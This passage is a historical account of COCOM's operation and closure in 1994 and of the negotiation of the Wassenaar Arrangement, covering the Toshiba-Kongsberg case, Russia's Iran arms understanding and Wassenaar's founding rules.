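# The end of COCOM in 1994 and the creation of the Wassenaar Arrangement

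## What COCOM was and how it worked

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), to jointly withhold militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. The members closed it on 31 March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. In July 1996, they and other states, including Russia, founded a larger and looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

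COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement are both examples of an export control regime, an informal group of states that agree on which exports to control and apply the controls through national laws. Items that need a government licence for export are set out in a control list. Members argue little about weapons and mainly dispute dual-use goods, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and precision machine tools. Governments coordinate these controls because a country that acts alone may achieve nothing. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) explains that the buyer can turn to another supplier, and exporters in the country that refused lose the business.

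### Members and lists

The allies agreed on the framework in November 1949, and COCOM began operations on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more joined by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, for a total of 17. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) describes the final membership as NATO without Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. A staff of about 20 worked in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, and the delegates met every week in a basement room.

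COCOM had no treaty, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever written down their understanding (*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, 1979). Several European governments faced strong opposition at home to an embargo on the East, and a treaty would have forced them to defend the embargo in parliament. The US government disclosed the committee's existence in 1953, but the members never published COCOM's lists, so researchers had to infer the contents by comparing national lists.

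COCOM kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list held most of the dual-use items and caused most of the quarrels. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) sets out the criteria that members adopted in 1978 for deciding which items were strategic. An item qualified if it was designed for military systems and used in them, or if it embodied unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces. It also qualified if the proscribed countries, COCOM's term for the states under embargo, had a shortage of it that they could not overcome in reasonable time during a war. That last criterion left a lot of room for argument because it depended more on Soviet backwardness than on the item's purpose.

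### One sale, step by step

Suppose a French firm in the 1970s wanted to sell a listed machine tool to a Soviet factory. It applied to the French government for an export licence, since COCOM did not deal with firms and had no law of its own. Officials compared the tool's specifications with the national control list, which followed the list COCOM's members had agreed in Paris. They could refuse the licence themselves, and they could also approve sales of some less sensitive items. To approve the sale of an embargoed item, they had to ask COCOM for an exception.

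The other members' delegates passed the request to their capitals. In Washington, five departments, advised by the CIA, considered what the tool could do, who would use it and for what, and whether the Soviet Union could buy the same thing outside COCOM. The rules called for an answer within 18 days, with an automatic extension of two weeks and further weekly extensions if the requesting government wished. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another's sale. This veto is the clearest difference between COCOM and Wassenaar, whose members each decide alone. If nobody objected, the French government issued the licence under French law.

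*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a case that went less smoothly. In 1976 an American toolmaker, the Cyril Bath Company, applied to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused because it thought the presses would help Soviet aircraft production. It changed its mind when it learned that France was supplying comparable machines, and asked COCOM to approve the sale. COCOM turned the request down because France had never admitted to its own sales, which it had made without seeking permission.

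COCOM rejected only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The United States had objected to 30 of the 31 requests rejected in 1977. It also made the most requests that year, 419, largely because American firms led in computers. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan, 1991) points out that the low rejection rate understates the force of the veto, because governments often held back requests they expected to fail.

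The veto also had no legal force. A government could go ahead after a refusal by declaring a "national interest" exception, which a State Department official said had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases out of the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt with its allies directly at a high political level.

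Changes to the lists also required consensus. Members reviewed the lists every few years, submitting proposals months ahead, and any member could block the removal of an item it wanted controlled or the addition of one it wanted to sell. Wassenaar's founders dropped the veto over exports but kept the consensus rule for the lists.

### What held the members together

Western European countries went along with the controls at first partly because of American aid. In 1949 that aid came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the US Congress threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Washington never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

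COCOM outlived that leverage by almost four decades, so aid cannot be the whole explanation. The members had a named adversary, and nearly all of them belonged to a military alliance against it. Casey recounts how the Soviet atomic bomb and the Korean War, which began in 1950, led a hesitant group to accept a broad embargo. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952. After the fighting in Korea stopped, European governments pressed for cuts, and by July 1958 the list was down to 118. It stood at 149 in 1976. The committee also let each government see what the others were withholding, which gave it less reason to fear that a neighbour would quietly take the business.

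The members never fully agreed on what the embargo was for. American officials often wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, reasoning that economic strength feeds military strength. Most European governments, which had more trade to lose, wanted to withhold only what had a clear military use. By Wrubel's count, the US control list had 214 categories in the late 1980s, only 124 of which matched COCOM's.

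American attempts to close this gap through pressure went badly. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that applied to European firms supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, and the United States lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

French officials interviewed for a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment said they would prefer a loose framework with general guidelines and no case-by-case review, which is close to what Wassenaar became. Nobody interviewed in Bonn or Paris questioned the ban on arms sales to communist states. The Office concluded that agreement on directly military technology would last as long as Western Europe saw the Soviet Union as a threat, but that dual-use technology might become more controversial. It also thought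 that American interest, more than anything else, kept COCOM going. Shared fear of the Soviet Union therefore sustained a fairly small core of controls, while the wider industrial embargo depended much more on the United States.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach began in 1980. A Soviet spy ring in the US Navy had revealed that American forces were tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, and a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could cut quieter propellers. It reached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading firm. Wrubel describes five contracts, negotiated in 1981. Toshiba Machine would supply four large milling machines, and the trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, would supply the computers that guided them. The Christian Science Monitor valued Toshiba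 Machine's contract at $17 million.

The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which made it possible to shape very complex propeller blades. COCOM's rules barred their sale to the Soviet Union, so the companies told their governments that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian site in Leningrad. Japanese licensing officials did not question the application, and nobody in the government noticed that the machine shipped was a different model from the one on the permit. Because the government did not recognise the sale as controlled, the request never reached Paris, where members could veto only the sales that national governments chose to submit.

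The sale took years to become public. Japanese officials said that a manager at the trading firm wrote to COCOM in late 1985 after failing to get money for his silence, while Pentagon officials said that they had pieced the story together from clues. According to a chronology in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), Japan denied the sale in 1986 and again in early 1987, then admitted it by the summer of 1987. COCOM could not punish anyone, so governments imposed the penalties. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Japan raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five and planned to more than double its staff of 34 inspectors. In August 1988 the US Congress passed trade sanctions against the companies.

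How much harm the sale did is uncertain. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare in response. But by March 1988, when Toshiba Machine and two of its executives were found guilty, American officials had contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The large estimates also suited people who wanted more spending on submarines. According to the CIA article, a personal account by an analyst on the case, many in the Defense Department used the intelligence to argue for it.

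Toshiba Machine had earlier turned the Soviet buyers away, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), a study of what COCOM implies for controls on China. COCOM existed to calm members' fears that other members would make the sales they refused, and in this case the fear was justified. France later defended its sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that COCOM "did not work very well".

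### The effect on Soviet technology

The most favourable evidence is modest. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. In a standard work on Soviet imports of Western technology, the economist Philip Hanson judged the embargo "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

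Mountain's figure needs to be treated with care because he was assessing his own programme. The controls contributed to the lead he described, but he did not say how much. His figure is also hard to reconcile with a later Pentagon calculation, which put the American lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and at 4 to 6 years a decade later. The Pentagon attributed the decline to Soviet acquisition of Western technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Soviet Union acquired some of the rest legally. In 1972 the Nixon administration allowed an American company to sell it precision grinding machines for ball bearings, and these machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

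Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet technological lag mainly to the Soviet economy. Factory managers had output quotas to meet, and trying a new process risked missing them. Foreign technology often arrived and then failed to spread. At one chemical plant, the managers made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns anticlockwise. By the time Soviet engineers could copy a production line, Western firms had usually moved on to newer technology. Such an economy would probably have lagged without any embargo, and nobody has found a convincing way to separate the embargo's effects from those of the economy.

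European and Japanese officials had a similar view while COCOM was still running. When asked in 1979, they generally said its absence would make only a small difference, because their governments would still restrict arms exports under national law and the Soviet Union had too little to sell to pay for large purchases of Western technology. They did expect looser controls on dual-use goods and the loss of weekly talks among exporting governments.

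## Why the members closed COCOM and decided to replace it, 1990–1994

By the start of 1990, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and COCOM's members were restricting trade with countries that many of them now wanted to help. They first tried to keep the committee useful by shortening its lists of restricted exports. In 1992 they began inviting the former target countries to work with them on export controls, and in 1993 they decided to close COCOM.

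### Shorter lists, 1990–1991

President George H. W. Bush ordered a review of the controls in January 1990 and announced his proposals to the allies in early May. He wanted to drop 30 of the 120 categories on COCOM's industrial list and narrow another 13, according to a statement and fact sheet held by the George H. W. Bush Presidential Library (1990). This would end controls on most off-the-shelf personal computers, which were already sold around the world, and on some mainframes for banks and airline reservation systems. He also proposed replacing the list by the end of the year with a much shorter "core list", built from scratch around the technologies that the Defense Department considered critical.

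A delegation from the National Academies was in Europe that week, asking officials and industrialists about export controls. Almost none of them wanted to abolish the controls. But the Europeans no longer found a Warsaw Pact invasion credible, and many, especially in Germany, saw the East as a future market. They welcomed the American proposal but doubted how far Washington would go. British officials wanted a core list of no more than 12 categories. A French foreign ministry official said that Soviet military capabilities had not decreased, though Soviet intentions had become less threatening, and that COCOM needed a complete overhaul to survive.

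The sharpest disagreement was over telecommunications. Many Europeans wanted to sell the Soviet Union modern equipment to help Mikhail Gorbachev restructure its economy. American intelligence agencies objected to fibre-optic systems there because the agencies would lose signals they could intercept. The French understood the objection but considered it a separate issue, since helping the West gather intelligence was not COCOM's purpose.

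In June 1990 the members cut the list by a third. On 23 May 1991 they agreed on the Core List, which halved what remained and left about a third of the original controls. They removed controls on most of the computers that American firms exported and loosened those on microprocessors, machine tools and aircraft. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (1991) presented the agreement as proof of COCOM's "continued relevance", so the US government evidently still meant to keep the committee. But the statement also justified the cuts on the grounds that some technologies were spreading so fast that the lists were becoming obsolete.

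### Former targets as partners, 1992

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, but COCOM went on treating its successor states as proscribed countries. On 1 May 1992, Hungary became the first country the members had ever removed from the list of proscribed destinations. A White House statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1992) attributed the removal to Hungary's democratic transition and its safeguards against the diversion of Western technology. In December 1992 the list still had 24 destinations, including Russia and the other 14 former Soviet republics, according to a British government answer in Hansard (1992), the record of the UK parliament.

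Hungary had received better access to Western technology after setting up its own export controls, and the members now offered more countries a similar bargain. The United States proposed an informal body for talks with former Warsaw Pact states. Hansard's *High Technology Exports* records the British minister Douglas Hogg telling parliament that a high-level COCOM meeting on 1 June 1992 had decided to invite the proscribed countries that had begun political reform to a COCOM Cooperation Forum. These countries would set up export controls that could stop Western machines from being resold, and COCOM would relax its own controls on sales to them in return.

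The members had not agreed how far to relax their controls, or when. Britain favoured modest procedural concessions at first, according to the archive's summary of a Foreign Office paper, *Page 156 from FCO 177-654*. Larger concessions, and eventually removal from the proscribed list, would follow as each country built effective controls and made progress on democracy and arms control. The American position was similar or slightly more cautious. US officials worried that the new governments had more pressing problems and understood export controls poorly, and they wanted to send technical help, according to the summary of a confidential British fax, *Pages 176-179 from FCO 177-654*. They also opposed inviting China and Vietnam, which were not undergoing major reform. The case for inviting them was that membership might encourage them to control their exports.

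The Forum left Russia in an odd position. Its officials could discuss export controls with a committee that still listed Russia as a target.

### From Vancouver to The Hague, 1993

The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, took the complaint to Bill Clinton, the new American president, at their Vancouver summit in April 1993. He handed Clinton five pages on COCOM and American restrictions, according to the declassified White House record, *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues* (1993). He said COCOM was holding up the Ilyushin-96, an aircraft project involving nineteen American firms, and preventing a company in British Columbia from buying Russian helicopters. Clinton promised to review the restrictions with Congress and see which they could repeal or change.

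Neither Clinton nor Yeltsin announced a decision on COCOM when they met in Vancouver in 1993. Yeltsin told reporters that Russians were "simply hurt" because America still treated their country as communist, and Clinton said he was reviewing the matter (*The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia in Vancouver*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993). Clinton went a little further in a separate session with Russian journalists, guessing that Congress and his own advisers might prefer a "phased movement out of the COCOM regime" (*Question-and-Answer Session With Russian Reporters in Vancouver*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993).

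On 23 April 1993, Clinton announced that the United States would review with its allies how to reorient controls on sensitive technology (Clinton, *Statement on Advancing U.S. Relations With Russia and the Other New Independent States*, 1993). When he met Yeltsin again in Tokyo on 10 July, he promised to support "a reorganization of COCOM for new business". Yeltsin replied that Russia would like to take part in the new organisation. Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, warned that the talks with other countries would take a lot of time, according to the White House's *Memcon with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1993).

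The United States put its proposal to the allies in the middle of that year. Lynn Davis, the under secretary of state responsible for it, described its aims to the Senate the following February. According to Davis (1994), in *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes in the Post-Cold War World*, the new body would deal firmly with "dangerous states", of which she named Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya. It would also help Russia and the other new states control their exports, and coordinate sales of conventional arms and sensitive dual-use goods. Davis expected it to help American exporters too, whose foreign rivals faced looser rules on sales to the "dangerous states".

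After several meetings of experts, the 17 governments met in The Hague on 16 November 1993. They agreed to close COCOM and create a successor, temporarily called the New Forum, and hoped to do both by 31 March 1994.

### The interim, from March 1994

The members closed COCOM on time, but its successor was not ready. According to the history published by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a meeting in the Dutch town of Wassenaar on 29–30 March 1994 confirmed the decision, and COCOM ceased to exist the next day. A dispute over Russia's arms sales to Iran helped delay the successor until July 1996. Lipson reports that COCOM's staff apparently reached the last day without learning whether they would have any part in it.

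The governments agreed to keep using the COCOM lists as the basis of their national controls until the new arrangement was in place. During this period, which some people called "NoCom", firms still needed a national licence to sell a listed item to Russia, but the other governments could no longer veto the sale. The lists also became a basis for controlling exports worldwide, not only to the East.

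Governments that shared the same lists could still make different decisions. Davis told the Senate that the United States was negotiating common understandings with its partners about the areas that needed "extreme vigilance", but each government would apply them itself. After the closure, the Clinton administration allowed exports to Russia of some computers and telecommunications equipment it had previously prohibited. Controls had already become much lighter. The US government reviewed about 120,000 dual-use licences a year in the mid-1980s and 27,000 in 1993, and it expected only about 16,000 in 1994.

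### Who began the closure, and why

The American delegation to the Wassenaar Arrangement traced the decision to the talks between Clinton and Yeltsin at Vancouver. In 1998, the journalist Michael Lelyveld claimed instead that Germany had demanded an end to COCOM when the Soviet Union broke up. Lipson reports both accounts along with several others. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the United States provided the main impetus. In a study of COCOM, Eric Noehrenberg described American officials as more reluctant, writing that they gave up on the committee after disputes among the members and pressure from Yeltsin and the Georgian leader, Eduard Shevardnadze.

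The declassified records partly support the American account. Yeltsin raised COCOM at Vancouver, and Clinton announced a review within three weeks, but in July he was still talking about reorganising COCOM. The records also cannot show what Germany was asking for in COCOM's confidential meetings. German pressure is plausible because the National Academies delegation found interest in eastern markets in 1990. That November, the German Social Democrat Klejdzinski told the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly in *Transfer of Technology to Countries of Central and Eastern Europe* (1990) that COCOM's rules were still an obstacle to development in the region. However, he was not speaking for the German government, and Lelyveld's claim is only one sentence long. Most likely the allies had been pressing for looser controls for years, and Yeltsin gave Clinton a reason to stop defending COCOM.

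COCOM's members removed about two-thirds of the controls during the Bush years, but some American hawks blamed Clinton alone for COCOM's end. A column in The Washington Times (2000) accused his administration of a deliberate "take-down" of COCOM. Stephen Bryen, who wrote the introduction to a 1995 book on the loosening of controls, also claimed that the administration had set out to eliminate the committee, but Lipson says this contradicts every other report he has seen.

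Lipson suggests that the main reason for closing COCOM was the American belief that the embargo was slowing market reform in Russia and the conversion of its arms factories to civilian work. Davis gave much the same explanation. The West was now trying to assist an economy that COCOM had helped to hold back. Governments were also more worried about whether their firms could compete in world markets.

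Resentment of American dominance added to the pressure. The United States required foreign firms to follow its rules when they re-exported goods of American origin, even to another COCOM member. European officials considered this a threat to their sovereignty, and British industrialists told the National Academies delegation it was "damned interference". Paul Freedenberg, who had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department under President Reagan, told Congress that because the allies saw COCOM as American-dominated, the United States had little choice but to accept a new organisation with much less discipline.

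### Iraq and the case for a successor

The members closed COCOM because of these complaints, but they wanted a successor mainly because of Iraq. During and after the Gulf War of 1991, Western governments discovered how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced. The US State Department concluded that "indiscriminate exports" of conventional weapons and sensitive dual-use technologies could threaten international security.

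COCOM was badly suited to this problem because its mandate covered only East-West trade, so its members could follow every rule and still sell to Iraq. Other groups already dealt with nuclear, chemical and missile technology, but none coordinated sales of conventional arms and the wider range of dual-use goods. The members had partly recognised the danger when they adopted the Core List, agreeing that each government would still control any items they dropped that could help a country build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to deliver them.

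Russia now also mattered as a seller. The Heritage Foundation's *Proliferation*, published two weeks before COCOM closed, listed reported Russian exports, most of them to China, that included uranium enrichment technology, submarine quieting technology and advanced ground attack planes. COCOM's 17 members could do little about such sales by themselves, which was a strong argument for including Russia in the successor.

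The new purpose was much vaguer than the old one. In 1950 the members could name the countries they feared. Now the governments agreed that they should not help to arm another Iraq, but they had not agreed on which countries posed that risk. In February 1994 Davis still did not know how far the European allies and Russia would go in keeping dangerous technology from the four states on the American list.

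### Whether cooperation grew as the threat faded

Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, found that cooperation among the members increased after the Soviet threat had gone, when it might have been expected to decline. They defined six categories of cooperative behaviour and compared the evidence for each in 1985–89 and 1990–94. Cooperation had already increased in most categories during the last years of the Cold War, and after 1989 it increased in all six. Cupitt and Grillot concluded that the members had come to see themselves as a community of liberal states, and that this explained the increase better than more conventional theories did.

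The result is strong evidence against the view that fear alone held COCOM together, but it does not show that a shared identity did. Cooperation could have increased because the members were asking less of one another. The cuts to the control list in 1990 and 1991 had left them less to disagree about, since a short list of plainly military technologies is easier to agree on than a long one that includes personal computers. The United States had also moved towards the position that European governments had held for years.

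The closure is also awkward for the finding, because members that were cooperating better than ever would have had less reason to abolish the committee through which they did it. Cupitt and Grillot can point out that cooperation continued after COCOM closed, since governments kept their existing policies after March 1994 and later founded a successor. But keeping a list at national discretion is a much weaker commitment than letting an ally veto a sale. A rise in cooperation under COCOM's rules is therefore weak evidence of how the same governments would behave without them.

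### Three explanations, and the contrast with NATO

Lipson tests three schools of thought in international relations against both the closure and the replacement.

Realists argue that states control exports together because they fear the same enemy or because a dominant state makes them. Both explanations predict COCOM's closure, since the Soviet Union had gone and the United States was less dominant economically than in 1949. They explain its successor less well. Realists would expect governments without a common enemy to let COCOM expire and use arms sales to increase their own wealth and influence. Instead, governments founded a larger body and could not agree on its targets. Some realists argue that weaker states join such bodies to gain a say and restrain the strongest member. Lipson doubts this because the United States could no longer credibly threaten its richer allies with heavy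 penalties for staying out.

According to the second school, neoliberalism, a regime is a bargain between states whose interests overlap. Institutions make bargaining easier, so members may keep one after the original problem has gone. This helps explain why governments wanted a successor, but it makes the closure harder to explain, because adapting COCOM might have spared them two years of negotiation. Lipson's main objection is that one cannot tell from the theory what kind of problem the members were trying to solve. A group needs monitoring and enforcement if each country gains by cheating while the others comply, as French toolmakers did in the years before the Toshiba sale, but it needs only a place to agree on rules if everyone mainly wants to follow the same ones. The Americans tended to think the successor had to deal with the first problem and the Europeans the second, and neoliberal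 theory does not explain why they held these views.

Constructivists try to explain where those views come from. They argue that states act partly on shared norms and on ideas about who they are. By 1993 Yeltsin was describing Russia and the United States as democratic partners, and an embargo aimed at Russia no longer fitted that relationship. Norms against the spread of weapons and in favour of broad international membership would explain why COCOM's successor was open to former enemies and named no target. Lipson finds this the most complete of the three explanations, though he concedes it offers no clear way to create a shared understanding where none exists.

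The Vancouver record suggests that both identity and commercial interest gave Russia reasons to want COCOM ended, so its support for the change cannot show which mattered more. Yeltsin appealed to friendship, but he also wanted to sell aircraft, and he argued that Russian and American arms firms should compete freely on price and quality. He mentioned that Russia was selling fighter planes to China.

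Comparing COCOM with NATO helps test all three explanations. NATO was also created against the Soviet Union, but its members kept it, so the loss of the enemy cannot by itself explain COCOM's closure. COCOM was also capable of change. Lipson notes that it was already turning towards the spread of weapons in general, and that its Cooperation Forum foreshadowed the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for working with its former adversaries.

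COCOM was harder to enlarge, however. J. Michael Cleverley, who had handled COCOM affairs at the US embassy in London, warned in 1989 that tensions would grow if 30 or 40 countries had to agree unanimously on every decision. Under the old rules, a Russian delegate could have blocked American exports. Russia also objected to COCOM itself and in March 1994 was asking for a completely new body. Russia disliked NATO too, but while NATO's members could defend one another without Russian help, they could not keep advanced weapons from countries like Iraq if Russia was willing to sell them.

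## The negotiation of the Wassenaar Arrangement and Russia's admission, 1994–1996

When COCOM closed in March 1994, its members had agreed to replace it but had not settled the successor's rules, lists or membership. They set up three working groups for what they then called the New Forum. One drafted its goals and procedures, another drew up the lists of goods to control, and the third handled administration. Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, which had cooperated with COCOM without joining it, also took part, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's published history. Frans Engering, a Dutch official and COCOM's last chairman, chaired the talks. In late October 1994 he expected to finish by the end of the year, but the talks went on until July 1996.

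### Russian arms for Iran

The main obstacle was Russia's arms trade with Iran. In January 1994, the American and Russian foreign ministers publicly welcomed the planned regime and noted that Russia wished to join. That spring, however, State Department officials said they would oppose Russian membership while Russia sold weapons to Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006). Since 1989, the Soviet Union and then Russia had agreed to supply Iran with 40 MiG-29 fighters, three Kilo-class submarines and several hundred T-72 tanks, as The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Promise on Iran Stirs Trouble at Home* reported. Iran sought these weapons to replace its losses from its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

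Yeltsin offered a compromise when he met Clinton in September 1994. Russia would complete its existing arms contracts with Iran but sign no new ones. Clinton described this as only "a conceptual agreement in principle". The two governments still had to decide what counted as arms and when the deliveries would end.

They had not done so by 21–22 December, when the New Forum governments met in Wassenaar. Lipson reports that the United States pressed the others to start the regime without Russia. The European governments refused because they thought a regime without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. The Europeans and Japan cared much less about Iran than the United States did, and were prepared to admit Russia first and deal with the sales later. Some observers speculated that Washington might compensate Russia if Iran claimed damages for cancelled orders. The meeting ended in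 deadlock, and in March 1995 the European Union's foreign ministers suggested inviting Russia to join the talks.

The Europeans had a strong practical argument for admitting Russia before it ended the sales, since Russia could sell to any buyer the others refused. But this would have given away one of the few things Washington could offer in return for ending them. John Barker, a State Department official, later told the Senate that the United States had "little direct leverage". He said it was asking Russia to give up billions of dollars in sales in exchange for joining a group that would restrict its sales further.

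### The understanding of June 1995

Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the outline of Russia's admission in the Kremlin on 10 May 1995. The declassified record, held by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), shows that their discussion of Iran was mostly about a nuclear reactor that Russia planned to supply. Clinton then asked Yeltsin to assure him that the arms ban would also cover arms-related technology on a recognised list, and Yeltsin agreed. Clinton said that Russia could be a full member if it accepted a cutoff date by the end of 1999. Yeltsin replied, "I guarantee it," and they shook hands.

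Clinton also had a reason for admitting Russia that had little to do with arms sales. Earlier in the conversation, Yeltsin had said that he saw "nothing but humiliation" for Russia in NATO's plans to expand. Clinton answered that Yeltsin should see those plans alongside Russia's entry into other international bodies, including the one that would replace COCOM. *The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia in Moscow* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1995) records Yeltsin saying that they had agreed to speed up Russia's entry into international economic institutions, "above all, the COCOM", which had closed more than a year earlier.

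Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed the detailed understanding, a confidential document known as the aide memoire, on 30 June 1995. Newspapers obtained the text in 2000, and Senator Joseph Biden quoted from it at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Gore-Chernomyrdin Diplomacy* (2001). Russia promised to sign no new contracts with Iran for arms or related technology and to finish its existing deliveries by 31 December 1999. It listed those deliveries in an annex and agreed not to renegotiate the contracts to add more weapons or different types. The list reportedly included tanks, armoured vehicles, torpedoes, aerial bombs and one Kilo-class submarine.

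In return, the United States supported Russia's participation as a founder of the new regime. It also said it was prepared to take "appropriate steps" to avoid penalising Russia under American law for the listed deliveries, provided the list was complete and Russia kept its promises.

### What became of the understanding

Russia delivered the submarine in 1997, as the understanding allowed, but it missed the 1999 deadline. It asked for an extension and kept delivering after Washington objected. It had probably also signed new contracts. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal* cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that Russia agreed to sell Iran about $200 million of arms between 1996 and 1999. The State Department maintained that, to the best of its knowledge, Russia had signed no new contracts for "advanced" conventional arms. Both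 statements could be true, since the department's covered only advanced weapons.

The New York Times published parts of the document on 13 October 2000, weeks before the presidential election in which Gore was a candidate. Republican senators accused him of secretly agreeing to ignore a 1992 law he had co-sponsored, which required sanctions on countries supplying Iran with destabilising advanced weapons. The administration replied that its military and intelligence experts had reviewed the listed weapons in 1995 and found that none triggered the law.

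In early November, the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told Washington that Russia would withdraw from the understanding on 1 December, and blamed the publicity. An American official interviewed by Boese (2000) for *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* called this explanation a "pretext" and said that Russia wanted to be free to sell.

The understanding probably reduced Russian sales for about five years. Biden told the hearing that Russia's arms deals with Iran under Clinton were a tenth of what they had been under George H. W. Bush. However, he was defending his party's candidate, and Iran had placed its largest orders before Clinton took office, so its purchases might have fallen anyway. Barker cited somewhat better evidence, which was that Russian officials and newspapers had complained that the understanding was costing Russia billions of dollars.

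The exchange also favored Russia, which could abandon its promises at a few weeks' notice. The United States could not take back the membership it had given in return, because Wassenaar's founding document contains no procedure for expelling a member and every decision needs the agreement of all members.

### From Russia's entry to the founding

Russia joined the talks at a meeting on 11–12 September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. That made 28 participants: COCOM's 17 former members, the six countries that had cooperated with it, and five former targets of its export controls. Lipson notes that Russia played only a limited part in the negotiations because it joined late. On 19 December 1995, the 28 governments agreed to establish the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the town where they had held five rounds of talks, and to base it in Vienna.

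The governments had still not settled some of the rules when they met in Vienna on 2–3 April 1996, with Argentina, South Korea and Romania as additional founders. They disagreed over undercuts, in which one government licenses a sale essentially identical to one that another has refused. Most delegations wanted a government to report an undercut when it issued the licence, but Russia wanted to report it only after completing the sale, when the government that had refused would have no chance to object. "We were not able to accept a sham of an organization," one delegate said, and the United States would not go ahead with the secretariat until Russia gave way.

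News reports at the time described the dispute differently. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cited an unnamed diplomat who said Russia had refused to notify the others of its arms sales to states the West considered pariahs. Lipson's version fits the outcome better, because the Russians later accepted the April text and the final rules require early notice of undercuts. Both accounts suggest the same commercial motive. A later report quoted by Lipson said Russia had wanted to use other governments' refusals as leads for its own sales.

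Like Russia, France and Germany resisted stricter rules. They opposed naming Iran and Iraq as targets, and joined Russia in opposing an American proposal for advance notice of arms sales to troubled regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, no participant seemed to want controls as strong as COCOM's, or the American dominance that went with them. The new arrangement would therefore probably have had loose controls even without Russia.

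The governments suspended the April meeting and resumed it on 11–12 July. Many delegates feared that another failure would end the project. Engering had stepped aside in frustration, and the Swedish diplomat Staffan Sohlman replaced him. Russia accepted the April text, Bulgaria and Ukraine joined, and the 33 governments founded the arrangement. By the end of the year, they still could not agree on whether the American or the German candidate should head the secretariat.

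### The rules

In July 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted its founding document, the Initial Elements, which is a political commitment rather than a treaty. Its stated aim is to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of weapons by making governments more open and responsible about exports of arms and dual-use goods. It also says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Each government alone decides whether to license an export, a rule known as national discretion.

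Members agreed to control everything on two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. The dual-use list has a basic tier and a second tier of sensitive items, some of which are classed as very sensitive. France and Russia accepted the dual-use list with a reservation. According to an undated text of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements*, they regarded it as a "reference list" to help governments select goods that could contribute to making conventional weapons.

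An item's tier determines how much members tell one another about exports to countries outside the group. For basic items, they report total refusals twice a year. For sensitive items, they report each refusal within 60 days, including the buyer's name and address, and total approved sales twice a year. For very sensitive items, they also promise "extreme vigilance", but each government sets its own conditions. Members report deliveries of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft, every six months.

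A state that wants to join needs the agreement of every member. Under the published criteria, members consider whether it produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it follows the main agreements against the spread of weapons, and whether its export controls are fully effective. In September 1994, the negotiators had also agreed that members should have "responsible" export policies towards the pariah states Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, though the Initial Elements do not name these four.

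This informal condition was less strict than it sounded. After the December 1996 plenary, Davis (1996) stated in *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting* that all members had common policies of not transferring arms to Iran, but Russia delivered its submarine to Iran the following year.

### Why China stayed outside

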